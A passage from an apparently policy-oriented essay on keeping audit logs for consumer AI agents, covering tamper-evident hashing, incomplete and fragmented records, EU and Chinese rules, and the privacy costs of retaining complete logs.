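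A log's reliability depends on how the provider creates it. If the model writes its own summary, such as "booked the flight for next Tuesday as requested", the summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. A log is more reliable when separate software records each tool call exactly as the agent sent it. For the flight, that log would show the date in the user's words, in the search and in the order, so a reader could find the step where the date changed.

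The provider also has a motive to change the log after a complaint. A common protection is to give each entry a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the one before. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later code. However, a provider that controls the whole log can recompute the codes to hide the change, unless it has already given a recent code to the user or another outsider.

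A log can be wrong even if nobody has altered it. Sun notes that judges examining blockchain records should check whether the data was true before it went onto the chain. Logs can also be incomplete. The lack of an approval record helps the user prove that the agent didn't ask for approval only if the log would have captured a request. Otherwise the provider can say that the record was lost.

Often no single company has the full record, because the model, the agent and the payment tool may come from different firms, each with its own log. Gardhouse and colleagues call this fragmented responsibility the "many-hands problem" and argue that duties to disclose information don't adequately solve it. It would help the user if every company used the same number for a given task and the agent's provider had to assemble the complete record.

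Few rules require any of this for ordinary consumer agents. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record logs, and providers and deployers to keep them for at least six months, but those duties don't apply before December 2027. Six months may also be too short for a flight booked eight months ahead. A 2025 draft of China's AI ethics measures, quoted by Xinmin Evening News in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), called for logs that can trace a fault to a stage and a responsible person. The draft set a standard for reviewing the work of companies and research institutions, so it wouldn't by itself let users see the logs.

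At the Fudan seminar, the lawyer Chi Cheng went further, saying that providers should keep complete operation logs. These would help users in disputes, but a complete log of the Shanghai trip might contain the user's calendar, ID number, card details and screenshots of messages from friends. It would attract thieves, and an opponent in an unrelated lawsuit could demand it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act doesn't adequately protect personal data when an agent moves between someone's private and working life, and a complete log would put data from both in one file.

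A user who deletes their conversation with the agent to protect their privacy may lose the only evidence of what they asked for, while the airline still has its record of the order.

A provider could reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different lengths of time. A court needs the instruction, the permissions, the approval request, the order and the software version to settle the dispute over the ticket. It doesn't need the friends' messages, and the log could record that the agent opened the calendar without copying its contents. The provider could delete screenshots after a few days unless the user reports a problem, and keep the short record until the trip is over and the time for complaints has passed. The user should receive a copy of that short record when the agent places the order, so they don't have to request it from the company they may later sue.
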